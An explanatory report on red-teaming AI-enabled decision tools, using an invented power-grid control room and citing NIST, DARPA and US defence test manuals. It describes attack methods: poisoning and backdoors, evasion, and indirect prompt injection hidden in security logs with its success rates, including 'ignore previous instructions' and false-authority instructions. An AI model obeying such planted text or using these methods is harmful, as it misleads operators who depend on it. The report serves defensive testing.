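# Red teaming of AI-enabled decision tools and operators' control under attack

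## What is tested, and who takes part

In a red team exercise, a group called the red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission and under agreed rules, while the people who depend on those systems carry on with their work. Armies used the idea to test plans long before computer security specialists used it to test networks. Some organisations now apply it to software that uses artificial intelligence to help people make decisions. The exercise is meant to find out what an attacker can break and whether users can still do their jobs once it is broken.

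### The tool and a worked example

An AI-enabled decision tool is software that uses an AI model to classify, rank, predict or recommend, and whose output a person uses to decide or act. The output might be a queue of security alerts sorted by urgency or a label on an aerial photograph. The broader term "AI-enabled system", as the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines it, also includes software that controls equipment by itself, whereas a decision tool by definition leaves the last step to a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* notes that military decision support systems do not "make" decisions but often influence them significantly. An attacker who can change a recommendation therefore has some influence over the decision, without any contact with the person who makes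 it.

Testers also need to know what counts as AI. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes programs that follow rules written by people, because ordinary software testing already handles them. It covers machine learning, in which a model is trained on a large number of examples instead of being given a procedure. A model that interprets images may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, few of which a person can interpret, and a small change in its input can change its output. The guidebook warns that this makes it hard for test teams to generalise from the tests they have run. It is written for US defence programmes, but hospitals and power companies face the same difficulty.

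In an invented example, operators in the control room of a regional electricity grid monitor the power flow on each line. When a line is close to overload, they open or close switches to reroute power. A decision tool takes in measurements from substations, predicts which lines will overload, and recommends switching actions in order of preference. An operator accepts or refuses each recommendation, and no switch moves without an operator's command. An intruder has entered the company's network and can alter some, but not all, of the measurements on their way to the tool. Because the intruder cannot move a switch, the intruder can do damage only by getting an operator to order a harmful switching action.

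### Three things to test

Testers can examine the model alone, the tool built around it, or the people working with the tool.

To test the model alone, engineers give it inputs with known correct answers and count how often it is right. In the control room, they would give it past states of the grid and compare its recommendations with those of experienced engineers.

The tool is everything between the substations and the operator: the data feeds, the checks on incoming data, the model, the screen and the alarms. A tool can be bad even if its model is good. For example, if a substation stops reporting and the software reuses the last measurement without warning, the model will produce a sensible result for an outdated state of the grid.

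A test of the people working with the tool needs real operators, a realistic workload and a task with a result that matters. It measures whether the power stayed on rather than whether a recommendation was right. An *AI attack effect* is a change in the AI component's output or performance caused by an attacker, such as a dangerous switching action at the top of its list of recommendations. A *mission effect* is a change in what the users can accomplish, such as a district without power. An AI attack effect can occur without a mission effect if an operator rejects the recommendation.

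US defence testing has a similar division. According to the National Academies, developmental testing checks components and their integration against technical specifications, while operational testing concentrates on tactics and operating concepts. The nearest civilian counterpart is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels: model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to stress an application, and field testing to see how people use it in ordinary conditions. These levels do not exactly match model, tool and people, because ARIA treats red teaming as a separate level, whereas an attacker can target any of the three.

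Results at one level of testing are a poor guide to results at another. In its pilot, NIST (2025) had annotators score applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. A chatbot that discussed television series scored 2.29 in model testing and 3.58 in field testing, when people used it. A meal-planning chatbot's score fell from 6.30 to 3.56. These are example scores from a small pilot, and NIST cautions that the two chatbots cannot be compared because they had different tasks.

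### Why a good model can fail its users

Much firmer evidence comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

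The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models were no more helpful than a search engine for choosing an action.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of cases, well below what they scored without users, partly because users had left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Performance fell further because users did not always include the models' correct suggestions in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct,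 and users were barely better than the models at telling which were correct.

Tests without real participants would not have revealed the problem. The models' scores on medical examination questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants did better, and their results were only weakly related to those of the real participants.

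A gap of the same size should not be expected in a control room, because the participants were members of the public with no training in the task, the models were old by current standards, and nobody was attacking anything. But training alone may not close the gap. Bean and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and in both cases worse than the AI alone. The causes of the gap are also general. A model test supplies complete and accurate inputs and stops at the output, while in use someone or something has to supply the inputs and someone has to judge the output. In the grid example, the intruder manipulates the inputs, which leaves the operator's judgement as the main protection.

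### Operational control

Operational control here means operators' ability to notice that a tool or network is compromised, stop relying on it, continue the task and restore a trusted state. Operators may have some of these four abilities without the others.

- **Notice.** An operator sees that something is wrong with the tool or its data. In the control room, the tool might report a heavy load on a line while the meters at both ends, which reach the operator by another path, show almost none.
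- **Stop relying.** The operators cease to act on the tool's output. This is harder than it sounds when the tool is usually right, the shift is busy and the evidence against it is one odd reading.
- **Continue.** They keep the grid running by a *fallback*, which is any means of working without the AI tool: manual work, another system or an earlier version. Control room staff might telephone the substations and follow written switching procedures.
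- **Restore.** They return to a state they have good reason to trust. Switching the tool back on does not achieve this if the intruder can still change its inputs.

A team that distrusts everything will notice every attack, but it will also reject a useful tool when there is no attack. Operational control therefore includes continuing to use the tool when it is sound, and exercises need periods without attacks to test whether operators do this.

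In this report, operational control refers to people's ability to keep doing their work under attack. Readers with a military background will know the term from US joint doctrine, where operational control (OPCON) is a command relationship. *Understanding OPCON* (Berry, 2010) quotes the doctrine's definition of it as authority over subordinate forces, which includes organising them, assigning tasks and setting objectives. A commander can hold OPCON over a unit by a valid order while everyone in that unit works from a falsified map.

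### The participants

| Role | Task | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Uses the tool to do the job | Runs the grid; accepts or refuses switching actions |
| Network defender | Protects the computer network | Searches the company's network for the intruder |
| Red team | Plays the attacker under agreed rules | Alters some of the measurements |
| Blue team | Defends or operates the system under test | Operators and network defenders together |
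| White cell | Runs the exercise, enforces the rules, collects the data | Halts play if the real grid is at risk; logs who noticed what, and when |

NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines the red team's purpose as demonstrating the impact of successful attacks and showing what works for the defenders.

The same NIST entry gives "blue team" two meanings. In one, the blue team defends against the red team over a significant period, in realistic conditions. In the other, it is a group of outside specialists who work with the system's owner to look for weaknesses, often before any red team arrives. Some programmes use the name for the system's owner, so readers of an exercise report need to check which group the term refers to.

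The white cell, or white team, referees the exercise. According to NIST's *White Team*, it helps to set the rules and the measures of success, enforces the rules, scores the teams, and makes sure that the exercise does not disrupt the defenders' real work. It usually writes up the lessons too. The results can be trusted only to the extent that this group is neutral, because an attacker who kept the score would have reason to overstate the harm from breaches, and the system's owner would have reason to understate it.

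Operators and network defenders may both sit on the blue team, but they see different evidence. Defenders see logins and network traffic, while operators might see a power flow that makes no physical sense. Defenders may find the intruder within minutes while operators who haven't been told go on accepting the tool's bad recommendations. Operators may also abandon the tool because it "seems off" and keep the grid running without ever learning that there was an intruder. Scoring only the defenders would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure, which would give the wrong picture of the operators' control of the grid in both.

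### From war games to chatbots

The colours in "red team" and "blue team" are usually traced to Prussia. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) credits them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game devised by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The paper dates the army's adoption of the game to 1812. *First principles red team blue team operations*, from the cybersecurity news outlet The CyberWire, gives the same origin but dates it to the 1820s.

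During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's archives, ethics rarely came up in discussion there, but moral judgements emerged when people played the Cold War Game, a RAND simulation from the mid-1950s. People in the middle of a task do things that an analysis of the task leaves out, which is the reason to include real operators in a test of a decision tool.

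Computer security specialists took up the practice as large shared computers spread. According to The CyberWire, the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against the Multics operating system, and his report the following year set out a method for breaking into systems. Testers still follow its main steps. The National Security Agency had red teams testing classified systems in the 1980s, according to Majumdar and colleagues. After the attacks of September 2001, US defence and intelligence agencies also set up groups to argue against prevailing assumptions. Since then, "red teaming" has meant either criticising a plan or attacking a working system, and the exercises described here are mainly attacks on working systems.

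The term narrowed when chatbots arrived. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red teaming exercise ever held. "AI red teaming" now often means only typing prompts into a chatbot to make it misbehave. The ARIA pilot used the term this way, and its red teamers tried to make one chatbot reveal the endings of television series, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. NIST counted a success when the chatbot released what it should have withheld or withheld what it should have released.

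Majumdar and colleagues argue that this narrow practice misses how models, users and surroundings interact, and they want red teams to start work as soon as someone proposes an AI system. They argue from principle and from experience in security, and do not measure the two approaches against each other. Prompting is a reasonable test for a public chatbot, whose user may well be the attacker. But a test that consists of typing hostile prompts leaves out the operator in the grid control room, who is the one under attack.

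## Where an attacker can interfere with an AI-enabled decision tool

In the invented control room, the intruder alters measurements on their way from the substations to the tool. An attacker could also interfere before engineers have trained the model, or later, on the operator's screen. The point of interference determines what access the attacker needs and what evidence reaches the operator.

### From the substation to the screen

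Each measurement has two uses. In live operation, a meter takes a reading, the network carries it to the control room, the model turns it into a recommendation, and a screen shows the recommendation to the operator, all within seconds. The company also stores the reading. Months later, engineers may clean the stored data, train a new version of the model on it, test that version, package it and install it. An attacker who alters a reading may therefore change the immediate recommendation, later recommendations from the retrained model, or both.

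*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), includes a diagram of this pipeline with eight numbered points where an attacker could intervene. The diagram is for military systems, but a civilian tool has much the same stages. The table applies the eight points to the control room and adds the display, which the diagram leaves out.

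| Point | Stage | What an attacker could change | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surroundings, while the company gathers training data | The conditions that the sensors record and the model learns from | Nothing at the time; bad advice later, in some situations |
| 2 | Sensor | The meter itself | A reading that disagrees with nearby meters |
| 3 | Feed from sensor to data store | Readings in transit | A disagreement, but only if other readings arrive by another path |
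| 4 | Stored data | Past records | Nothing until engineers retrain the model |
| 5 | Model | The trained model's internal numbers | Normal behaviour, except in cases the attacker chose |
| 6 | Live feed into the model | The quality or timing of current data | Missing values, or advice that lags behind events |
| 7 | Model's answers | Nothing; the attacker sends queries to learn about the model or its training data | Usually nothing |
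| 8 | Surroundings, during use | Something in view of a sensor that the model misreads | A confident wrong answer about an ordinary-looking scene |
| – | Display | The recommendation on the screen | A false picture from a sound model |

Operators cannot be expected to catch an attacker who tampers with stored records or probes the model; that is work for engineers and network defenders. Operators have a better chance of catching false readings, provided they can compare them with a source the attacker does not control. If the raw readings on the screen come through the same altered feed as the tool's inputs, the two will match even though both are wrong.

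Software does not necessarily check a sensor's readings against other sensors or earlier readings. In *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, researchers supplied false readings from a laser distance sensor. One set showed obstacles close by in seven of eight directions, which did not match the robot's surroundings. The attacks succeeded every time, which suggests that the controllers made neither check.

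### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and hidden instructions

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model in full, while in a *black-box* attack they know little or nothing about its workings and may only be able to send it inputs and see the answers. The taxonomy treats predictive AI, such as the grid tool, separately from generative AI, such as a language model.

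**Evasion** means changing an input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer, often so slightly that a person notices nothing odd. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road sign classifier with stickers. Other kinds of data leave an attacker less freedom. Network traffic has to follow technical rules, and methods developed for images tend to produce traffic that could not exist. In power measurements, the flows into and out of a substation must balance, so a crude falsification could fail a simple arithmetic check.

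**Poisoning** means interfering with training, through the data or the model itself. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which engineers can usually detect with routine accuracy measures. Targeted poisoning changes the answers in only a few chosen cases. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case close to the grid example. Companies often retrain the software that detects attacks on industrial plants, using recent operating data, because normal conditions drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can get the detector to treat them as normal, so it misses the real attack. A model bought from a supplier can also contain a backdoor, which may survive further training by the buyer.

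**Extraction** means querying a model to learn about its structure or its internal numbers. It does no damage to the operation by itself, but it often prepares for another attack, because an attacker who knows how the model works can design a much better evasion.

US defence testers have to cover most of this list. DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024), which applies to AI-enabled systems that the US Department of Defense acquires, requires survivability testing to include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Unlike NIST, the manual defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which is an ordinary use of AI. Its "interrogation", meaning querying an AI system for information, is closer to NIST's extraction. A test plan that uses either word should define it. The manual does not apply to generative AI, so it does not cover the remaining attack.

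**Indirect prompt injection** means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads. The model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so anyone who can write some of the data can try to insert instructions. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the tool's legitimate user. The text can also reach the model through a camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in view of AI systems that control drones and vehicles, including a real robotic vehicle.

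Security alert tools are especially exposed because they read text that attackers have written. A computer log records the web addresses a visitor requested and the usernames they tried, and an intruder chooses both. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested a language model on three tasks: classifying log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. They combined these tasks with four styles of hidden instruction and four levels of defence to make 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones.

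Plain orders to ignore previous instructions never got a malicious entry classified as harmless. False claims of authority did so in 68% of cases without a defence. The rate fell to 15% when the researchers marked the log fields as untrusted data. It was 22% when they also filtered out suspicious phrases, and 33% when they instead restricted the model's answer to fixed options. With 120 entries per condition, the difference between 15% and 22% could be chance, but the increase to 33% is probably real. Averaged over all tasks and attack styles, the success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with the best one.

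Instructions disguised as encoded text had no effect in any condition, so they serve as a rough baseline and suggest that the model did not overlook the malicious entries on its own. The logs were synthetic, no human analysts took part, and the only model tested was GPT-4o mini, which is several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current product would perform. But the weakness, that the model receives evidence and instructions as the same kind of text, does not depend on the model's age.

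### The attacker's means and the effect on the AI

Bastian sorts attacks by their *vector*, the means the attacker uses, and their *effect*, what changes as a result. Either one can be AI, or it can be cyber or *electronic warfare*, which includes jamming and faking radio signals. The examples in the table are from the control room.

| | Cyber or electronic warfare vector | AI vector |
|---|---|---|
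| **AI effect** | In scope: an intruder alters measurements, and the tool recommends a dangerous switching action | In scope: an attacker calculates readings that this particular model will misinterpret |
| **Cyber or electronic warfare effect** | Out of scope: an intruder shuts down the company's email | Out of scope: an attacker uses a chatbot to write a message that tricks an employee into giving up a password |

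DARPA's exercise programme uses an attack's effect to decide whether it counts. This rule is sensible because an intruder in the control room can change the tool's advice by using a stolen password and altering a few numbers, without any knowledge of machine learning.

Without such a rule, testers may examine only part of an ordinary intrusion. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks to other taxonomies, so a test plan based only on their taxonomy could omit the break-in that gives an attacker access to the inputs. A conventional security test would include the break-in but might end before anyone checked how the model responded to the altered inputs.

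DARPA's boundary is too narrow for a decision tool because it excludes attacks that change only what the screen shows. If an intruder changes the recommendation on the screen, the model's output stays the same, so there is no AI attack effect and the attack is out of scope. It still misleads the operator as badly as an attack on the model would. The omission is acceptable for DARPA because its first two test systems are a ground vehicle and a drone that steer themselves. An organisation whose staff act on what a screen shows them should include the screen in the scope of its red teaming.

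### Visible and silent failure

Operators can see that a tool has stopped, but its failure is silent if it keeps giving advice that is plausible and wrong. NIST's taxonomy similarly separates *availability* attacks, which disrupt users' timely and reliable access to a system, from *integrity* attacks, which make the system produce output that suits the attacker. The two distinctions don't match exactly. Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything counts as an availability attack, even though the tool keeps running and operators might notice only that its advice has become less useful.

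Silent failure is usually a greater threat to operational control than a visible outage. When the tool's advice is wrong but plausible, operators have no reason to use their fallback, and each recommendation they accept can make the situation worse. When the screen goes blank, they know something is wrong and cannot keep relying on the tool, but continuing the work and restoring the system can still be very hard if the fallback is poor or they have only seconds to act.

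Attackers have reason to prefer silent failures, because an operator can respond to a visible one. Earlier attacks on drones that follow a person at a fixed distance made them lose their target, but an operator can select the target again. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) instead made the drone misjudge the distance and fly closer while it continued to track, so that someone could capture or crash it.

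A silent failure may also be an omission. In Pandey and Bhujang's summarising task, hidden text that imitated the log's formatting succeeded in 96% of cases when there was no defence. The resulting summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nothing needed doing, but none explicitly labelled the malicious entry as harmless. An automatic check for false "harmless" labels would have missed all of them, and an analyst who read only the summaries might have missed them too.

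Alarms are of limited help because an attacker can adapt an attack to evade them. Xie and colleagues tested software that raises an alarm when a tracked object moves or changes shape in an unnatural way. One such program detected 60.7% of their basic attacks on recorded video, but only 2.8% of attacks adapted to evade it. Another raised an alarm for 52.4% of the adapted attacks, but also for 66.3% of cases in which a person carried an ordinary umbrella, so an operator would learn almost nothing from its alarms.

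### Attacks on complete products

Most academic attacks target a model by itself. Two overlapping teams led from the University of California, Irvine, tested attacks on products anyone can buy.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models, all from leading brands, that recognise road signs and display them to the driver. They reproduced three published attacks that use printed patterns to stop a model from detecting a sign. They developed the patterns on two publicly available sign-recognition models, without access to the cars' own software. Some cars recognised stop signs, some recognised speed limits and one recognised both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, sign-recognition model, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine.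 They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which targeted the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks transferred from one model to another.

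Wang and colleagues think one major reason is a design feature they found in three of the four cars. Once the software has detected a sign, even for a second, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car display a nonexistent sign needs to work only once. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack with a 90% success rate at each chance will hide a real sign throughout on only 35% of drives (0.9 to the tenth power). An attack with just a 10% success rate at each chance will create a false sign at least once on 65% of drives. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding and false-sign attacks to account for this feature, some success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full knowledge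 of the model.

The feature cannot explain the whole result. The one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that failed had it.

In the drone study, the attacker carries an umbrella printed with a pattern. The tracking software locks onto a small part of the pattern and treats the smaller image as a person who has moved away, so the drone flies closer. The team first attacked a tracking system that they had built and fully understood. For safety, someone carried the drone forward by hand, moving it as its software would have. The team tried the full version of the attack on two tracking models, from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, and it succeeded every time.

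They then flew three consumer drones ten times each, without knowledge of their software:

| Drone | Within 9 m (range of a net gun) | Within 6 m (range of an attack on its camera) | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own system, full attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | Starts closer than this | Starts closer than this | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | Starts closer than this | Starts closer than this | 80% |

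Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on the commercial drones. With ten flights per drone, the percentages are also rough.

Success rates fell in both studies when the researchers moved from models they knew to unfamiliar products, but testers have no standard reduction to apply. One of the two attacks that always defeated the car's stop sign recognition had transferred between models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. Published results also go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated assistant, built from earlier research on hidden instructions, predicted a 92% success rate for plain orders to ignore previous instructions, but the real model's rate was zero. Testers therefore need to try an attack on the tool itself before assuming the attack will work or fail.

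Field conditions would probably lower many of these rates further. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) calls its success rates an upper bound because the researchers gave the hidden text directly to the language model instead of having a camera read it. DARPA's *SABER* page notes that researchers usually test attacks under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. That statement concerns military systems, but Vassilev and colleagues list several real civilian cases, such as fraud against face recognition services.

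Neither the car study nor the drone study measured whether a person would have stepped in. In the drone study, Xie and colleagues recorded the controller's screen during one flight. It showed the tracking box shrunk onto a patch of the umbrella while the drone descended at 2.5 metres per second and flew forward at 5 metres per second. A pilot watching the screen could have seen that something was wrong. Xie and colleagues also surveyed 200 people, but about the umbrella rather than the screen, and only 5.9% found its pattern suspicious.

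## How an exercise is planned and run

To learn whether a person would step in, an organisation has to attack the tool while its users are working. The most detailed public method is set out in a 2025 interim cyber guidebook from the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In a *cooperative assessment*, testers and the system's owners look for weaknesses together while no one is actively defending it. In an *adversarial assessment*, a red team attacks while real users and defenders carry out a realistic mission.

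These two stages are older than the guidebook. DOT&E (2014) divided cybersecurity testing this way, and the Navy's test organisation, OPTEVFOR (2025), kept the division in its handbook. The method suits computer systems in general, so it needs some additions for a tool whose faults may lie in its data rather than its code. Civilian organisations can follow the same sequence on a smaller scale, although the defence rules do not bind them.

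### Five steps

| Step | Who takes part | What they may do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify critical missions | Owner, managers, operators | Talk and read documents | A short list of tasks that must not fail |
| Assess mission risk | The same people, with engineers, defenders and someone who plays the attacker | Work through attacks on paper | Ranked attack paths to test |
| Cooperative assessment | Testers, owner, engineers, defenders | Attack openly, with the owner's help; defenders state their responses but do not carry them out | A list of weaknesses and of intended responses |
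| Repair | Owner and engineers; testers check the results | Change the tool, the network and the procedures | A repaired system and a list of what remains |
| Adversarial assessment | Red team, operators, network defenders, white cell | Attack within agreed rules; defenders and operators respond freely | Evidence of mission effects and operational control |

The sequence starts with the users' work because a red team that doesn't know which missions matter tends to attack whatever is easiest to break into. In the grid control room, the company might name two critical missions: keeping power on in a district with two hospitals, and restoring supply after a storm. An intruder who can alter measurements from the substation next to the hospitals would then matter far more than one who reads the company's holiday rota.

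In the second step, the team works out how an attacker could make those missions fail. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), Manual 5000.103 of the US Department of Defense (which now uses the name Department of War), sets a minimum for this step. The team must trace the paths an attacker could take, estimate the risks for a chosen mission, and play through the attacks in a group that includes operators, design engineers and people who represent the attackers and the defenders. The method the manual gives as an example is in the department's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), which first appeared in 2018.

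A mixed group can find attack paths that none of its members would find alone. In the control room, an engineer may know that a maintenance contractor can write to the data store that supplies the tool's measurements. An operator may know that nobody has time on winter evenings to check the tool's readings against the meters. Together, these facts suggest a promising attack. The manual says that the results should "inform, and not limit" later testing, since a group can rank only the attacks it has thought of.

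#### The cooperative assessment

Under DOT&E's 2014 memorandum, this stage serves to describe the system's cybersecurity comprehensively in a fully operational context and, when necessary, to replace the attacker's reconnaissance. A red team rarely has the months that a real intruder may spend learning how a network is organized, so testers get network diagrams, user accounts and time with the engineers.

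For the grid tool, testers would check each point of interference in turn. They would feed the model altered measurements, look for ways to change the stored training data, and cut off a substation to see whether the screen shows that its readings are missing. Some of this work requires machine learning specialists, whom a conventional security team may not have.

Under Manual 5000.103, developmental testers measure a system's normal performance as a baseline before they attack it, and they may also search it for intruders already there. With an AI tool, the baseline has to include how often the tool is wrong when nobody is interfering with it. Otherwise the testers may mistake an ordinary error for the effect of an attack, or the reverse.

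During this stage, data collectors record how the defenders would respond, but the defenders do not carry out those responses. Suppose testers take over an account on the server that stores the measurements. A defender sees the unusual login and would normally lock the account. Doing so would cut off the testers' access, and they might never discover that the server also accepts false readings. The defender instead tells a data collector what they saw, when they saw it and what they would have done, and the account stays open.

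The defenders' accounts of how they would respond are useful for finding gaps in procedures, such as nobody knowing who may lock an account at night. They are weak evidence of what would happen in a real attack, because the defenders know they are being tested and do not have to live with the results of their choices. Locking the account might also cut off the tool's data, which nobody will discover if the response is only described and not carried out.

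#### Time for repairs

The owners then get time to fix what the testers found. Without that time, the red team could simply use a weakness already on the list, and an expensive exercise would confirm what was already known. Manual 5000.103 calls its own version of this cycle "test-fix-test". Developmental testers must verify that each repair works and does not create a new weakness before the last review that precedes operational testing.

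Repairing a model can take longer than repairing other software. If testers find poisoned training data, engineers may have to remove it and train a new model. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, notes that separate training runs on the same data may produce different models. Testers therefore have to repeat the general accuracy tests on the new model, as well as the attack that prompted the repair.

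Some weaknesses will remain because repairing them is too expensive or slow. The owner may want to keep them out of the next test, but Manual 5000.103 forbids developmental testers from excluding a component because they know it will fail. The same rule makes sense in an adversarial assessment, because operators need to be able to handle a known weakness that the company will leave unrepaired for a year.

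#### The adversarial assessment

In the last step, the red team tries to cause a mission effect, and the operators and defenders respond as they would on an ordinary day. Defenders may now lock accounts and disconnect servers, and operators may refuse the tool's advice and switch to a fallback. The white cell watches both sides and keeps a common clock so it can later match each attack to what people saw and did.

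This stage needs real users because stand-ins know different things. A test engineer at the operator's desk would understand the model better but know the grid less well. The engineer might miss a power flow that any experienced operator would find absurd, or might distrust the tool from the start. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed that simulated users are no substitute either.

The workload has to be realistic because it determines how much attention each recommendation gets. An operator with nothing to do but consider one recommendation will probably check it against the meters. During a storm, with three lines close to overload and two telephones ringing, the same operator may accept it after a glance. Real work also involves faulty sensors, late readings and other oddities unrelated to an attack. If the exercise leaves them out, the attack will be the only strange thing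 on the screen, and operators will seem better at noticing attacks than they are.

A realistic workload also exposes harm caused by the defence itself. A network defender who isolates an infected server may cut off the measurements the operators need for manual work. In the cooperative assessment, that response would have been recorded as correct.

### Where the attacker starts and who knows

The guidebook distinguishes three starting positions for an attacker. An *outsider* has no access and attacks from outside the organisation's network. A *near-insider* is close to the system, physically or on the network, but has no right to use it, like a visitor who finds a live network socket in a substation. An *insider* has legitimate access, like the maintenance contractor with an account on the measurement server.

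The red team's starting position affects what the exercise can test. Starting as an outsider tests the outer defences, but if they hold, the operators may spend the whole exercise running an undisturbed grid. Starting as an insider makes it much more likely that altered data will reach the tool, but reveals nothing about how an attacker would get in. To test operational control, at least part of the exercise should start close to the tool.

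The white cell can move a red team from one position to another with a *white card*, a simulated event or granted access that lets the exercise proceed where a real attack would be unsafe, too slow or impossible. The guidebook takes this definition from the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (Manual 5000.99, 2024). If the red team has failed for a week to enter the control room's network, the white cell can give it a working account. If the red team gets an operator to order a harmful switching action, the white cell can show the district blacked out on the operators' screens without moving the real switch.

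White cards are particularly useful for simulating slow attacks on AI. A red team that alters stored measurements might have to wait months for engineers to retrain the model. With a white card, the white cell can install a model already trained on altered data and see how the operators cope.

Every white card replaces a piece of evidence with an assumption. When a white card grants the red team access, the owner does not learn how hard that access is to obtain, and a simulated blackout does not prove that the switching action would have caused a real one. If the white cell tells the operators that the tool is compromised, the exercise can still measure how well they stop relying on it and carry on with their work, but not whether they would have noticed the compromise, which is the purpose of the test. Manual 5000.103 requires developmental test reports to record the use of white cards,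 and readers of any exercise report should look for them.

The manual also lets developmental testers split an attack into separate events when running it from start to finish would be too risky. A company could test the break-in on a copy of its network, the altered readings on a copy of the tool, and the bad recommendations on operators in a training simulator. This is probably the most practical design for a civilian organisation that cannot let anyone attack its live systems. Its weakness is that each event may succeed separately even when, in a continuous attack, the defenders would have caught the break-in and warned the operators.

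An exercise needs *trusted agents*, insiders who know about the attack and keep it from the people under test. When a defender reports an intrusion and wants to call the police, a trusted agent can find out whether the intruder belongs to the red team. Trusted agents also need enough authority to stop the exercise if the real grid is in trouble. The group should be small because each additional member makes it more likely that the control room will hear about the exercise. Manual 5000.101 uses the same term for someone who helps testers build and maintain the test data, so planners who draw on both documents should state which meaning they intend.

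*Rules of engagement* are the agreement between the system's owner and the testers who attack it. Manual 5000.103 requires a review before each developmental test to examine the whole agreement, including its lists of approved targets and of systems the testers must not touch. The test plan also has to state how freely the testers may move through the system and adapt to what they find. If the rules are too tight, the testers can only follow a script, which a capable defender may soon recognise.

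Rules for an AI tool have to settle some points that an ordinary security test can ignore:

- May the red team alter stored data that engineers will later use for training?
- How many queries may it send to the model, and may it keep what it learns?
- Does the tool continue to learn during the exercise?
- Who holds a clean copy of the model and its data, and who checks it before the tool goes back into service?

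### What Manual 5000.101 adds for AI

The manual's most useful addition is a requirement, unrelated to attackers, that testers keep some data from the developers. Developers train the model on one dataset, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers. The testers' own set, the *independent test dataset*, shares no examples with those three, and the developers never see it. It has to represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs and contain both new and familiar conditions. In the control room, the company could withhold its records of last winter's storms.

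Developers who have seen a test can produce a model that passes it without having learned the underlying task. This can happen even if they don't intend to cheat. If they choose between ten versions of a model by comparing scores on the same data, part of the winner's score will be due to luck with those particular cases. An organisation that trusts such a score will start its red team exercise with a false idea of how well the tool performs when it is not under attack.

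Test plans also have to state when and how often the models are trained, including during the test, and to track each version of the model and its data. If the grid tool learns from new measurements every night and the red team starts altering them on Monday, the operators will be using a different model by Friday. Without version records, nobody can tell whether bad advice on Friday came from that day's altered readings or from what the model learned earlier in the week.

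Testers have to look at the complete system as well as each model in it. A model may change when engineers compress it to run on smaller hardware, and an attack on one model may matter only because another model uses its output. The manual also calls for measuring how users perform, including whether they can predict the system's behaviour and respond when it does something unexpected.

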